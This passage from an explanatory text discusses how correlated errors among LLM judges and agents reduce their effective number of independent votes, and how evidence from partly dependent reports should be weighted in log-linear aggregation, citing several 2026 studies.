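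- *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock-market calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The three models were worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

Adding agents doesn't solve the problem, because the formula never exceeds 1/r. At the nine judges' average correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The measurements don't prove that shared training data cause the correlation, since hard questions also make unrelated judges err together. The numbers also vary widely between tasks, so there is no general way to convert a number of models into a number of independent observations.

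Discussion can reduce diversity further. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched for a good location and copied each other more than human participants had. Most were in the same region within a few rounds, after which they could learn little from their neighbours' positions.

The averaging in the log-linear rule corrects properly for double counting only when agreeing opinions are exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much to count reports whose errors are partly correlated. In their test, two sources each produce three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. If a source's three reports agree, they count as 3 independent reports when their errors are independent, 1.70 when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 1 when the reports are copies.

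Telling models to count each source only once can therefore help or harm. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The added error almost equalled the error of the rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly exact. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, but its answers improved on average. Strong models can evidently do the Bayesian calculation when the prompt states how reliable and how dependent the reports are, but in an ordinary conversation they would have to guess both.

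A designer could meet more of the theorems' conditions by giving agents new documents in every round, asking them for the likelihood of each document under each hypothesis in a fixed list, and having a program apply the log-linear rule. The remaining danger would be a misreading that all agents share. Suppose correct readings would add an average of 0.1 per round to the log-odds of the true hypothesis, but every agent's reading is too low by 0.2. The log-odds then fall by an average of 0.1 per round, and all the agents become certain of the wrong hypothesis, however many of them there are.
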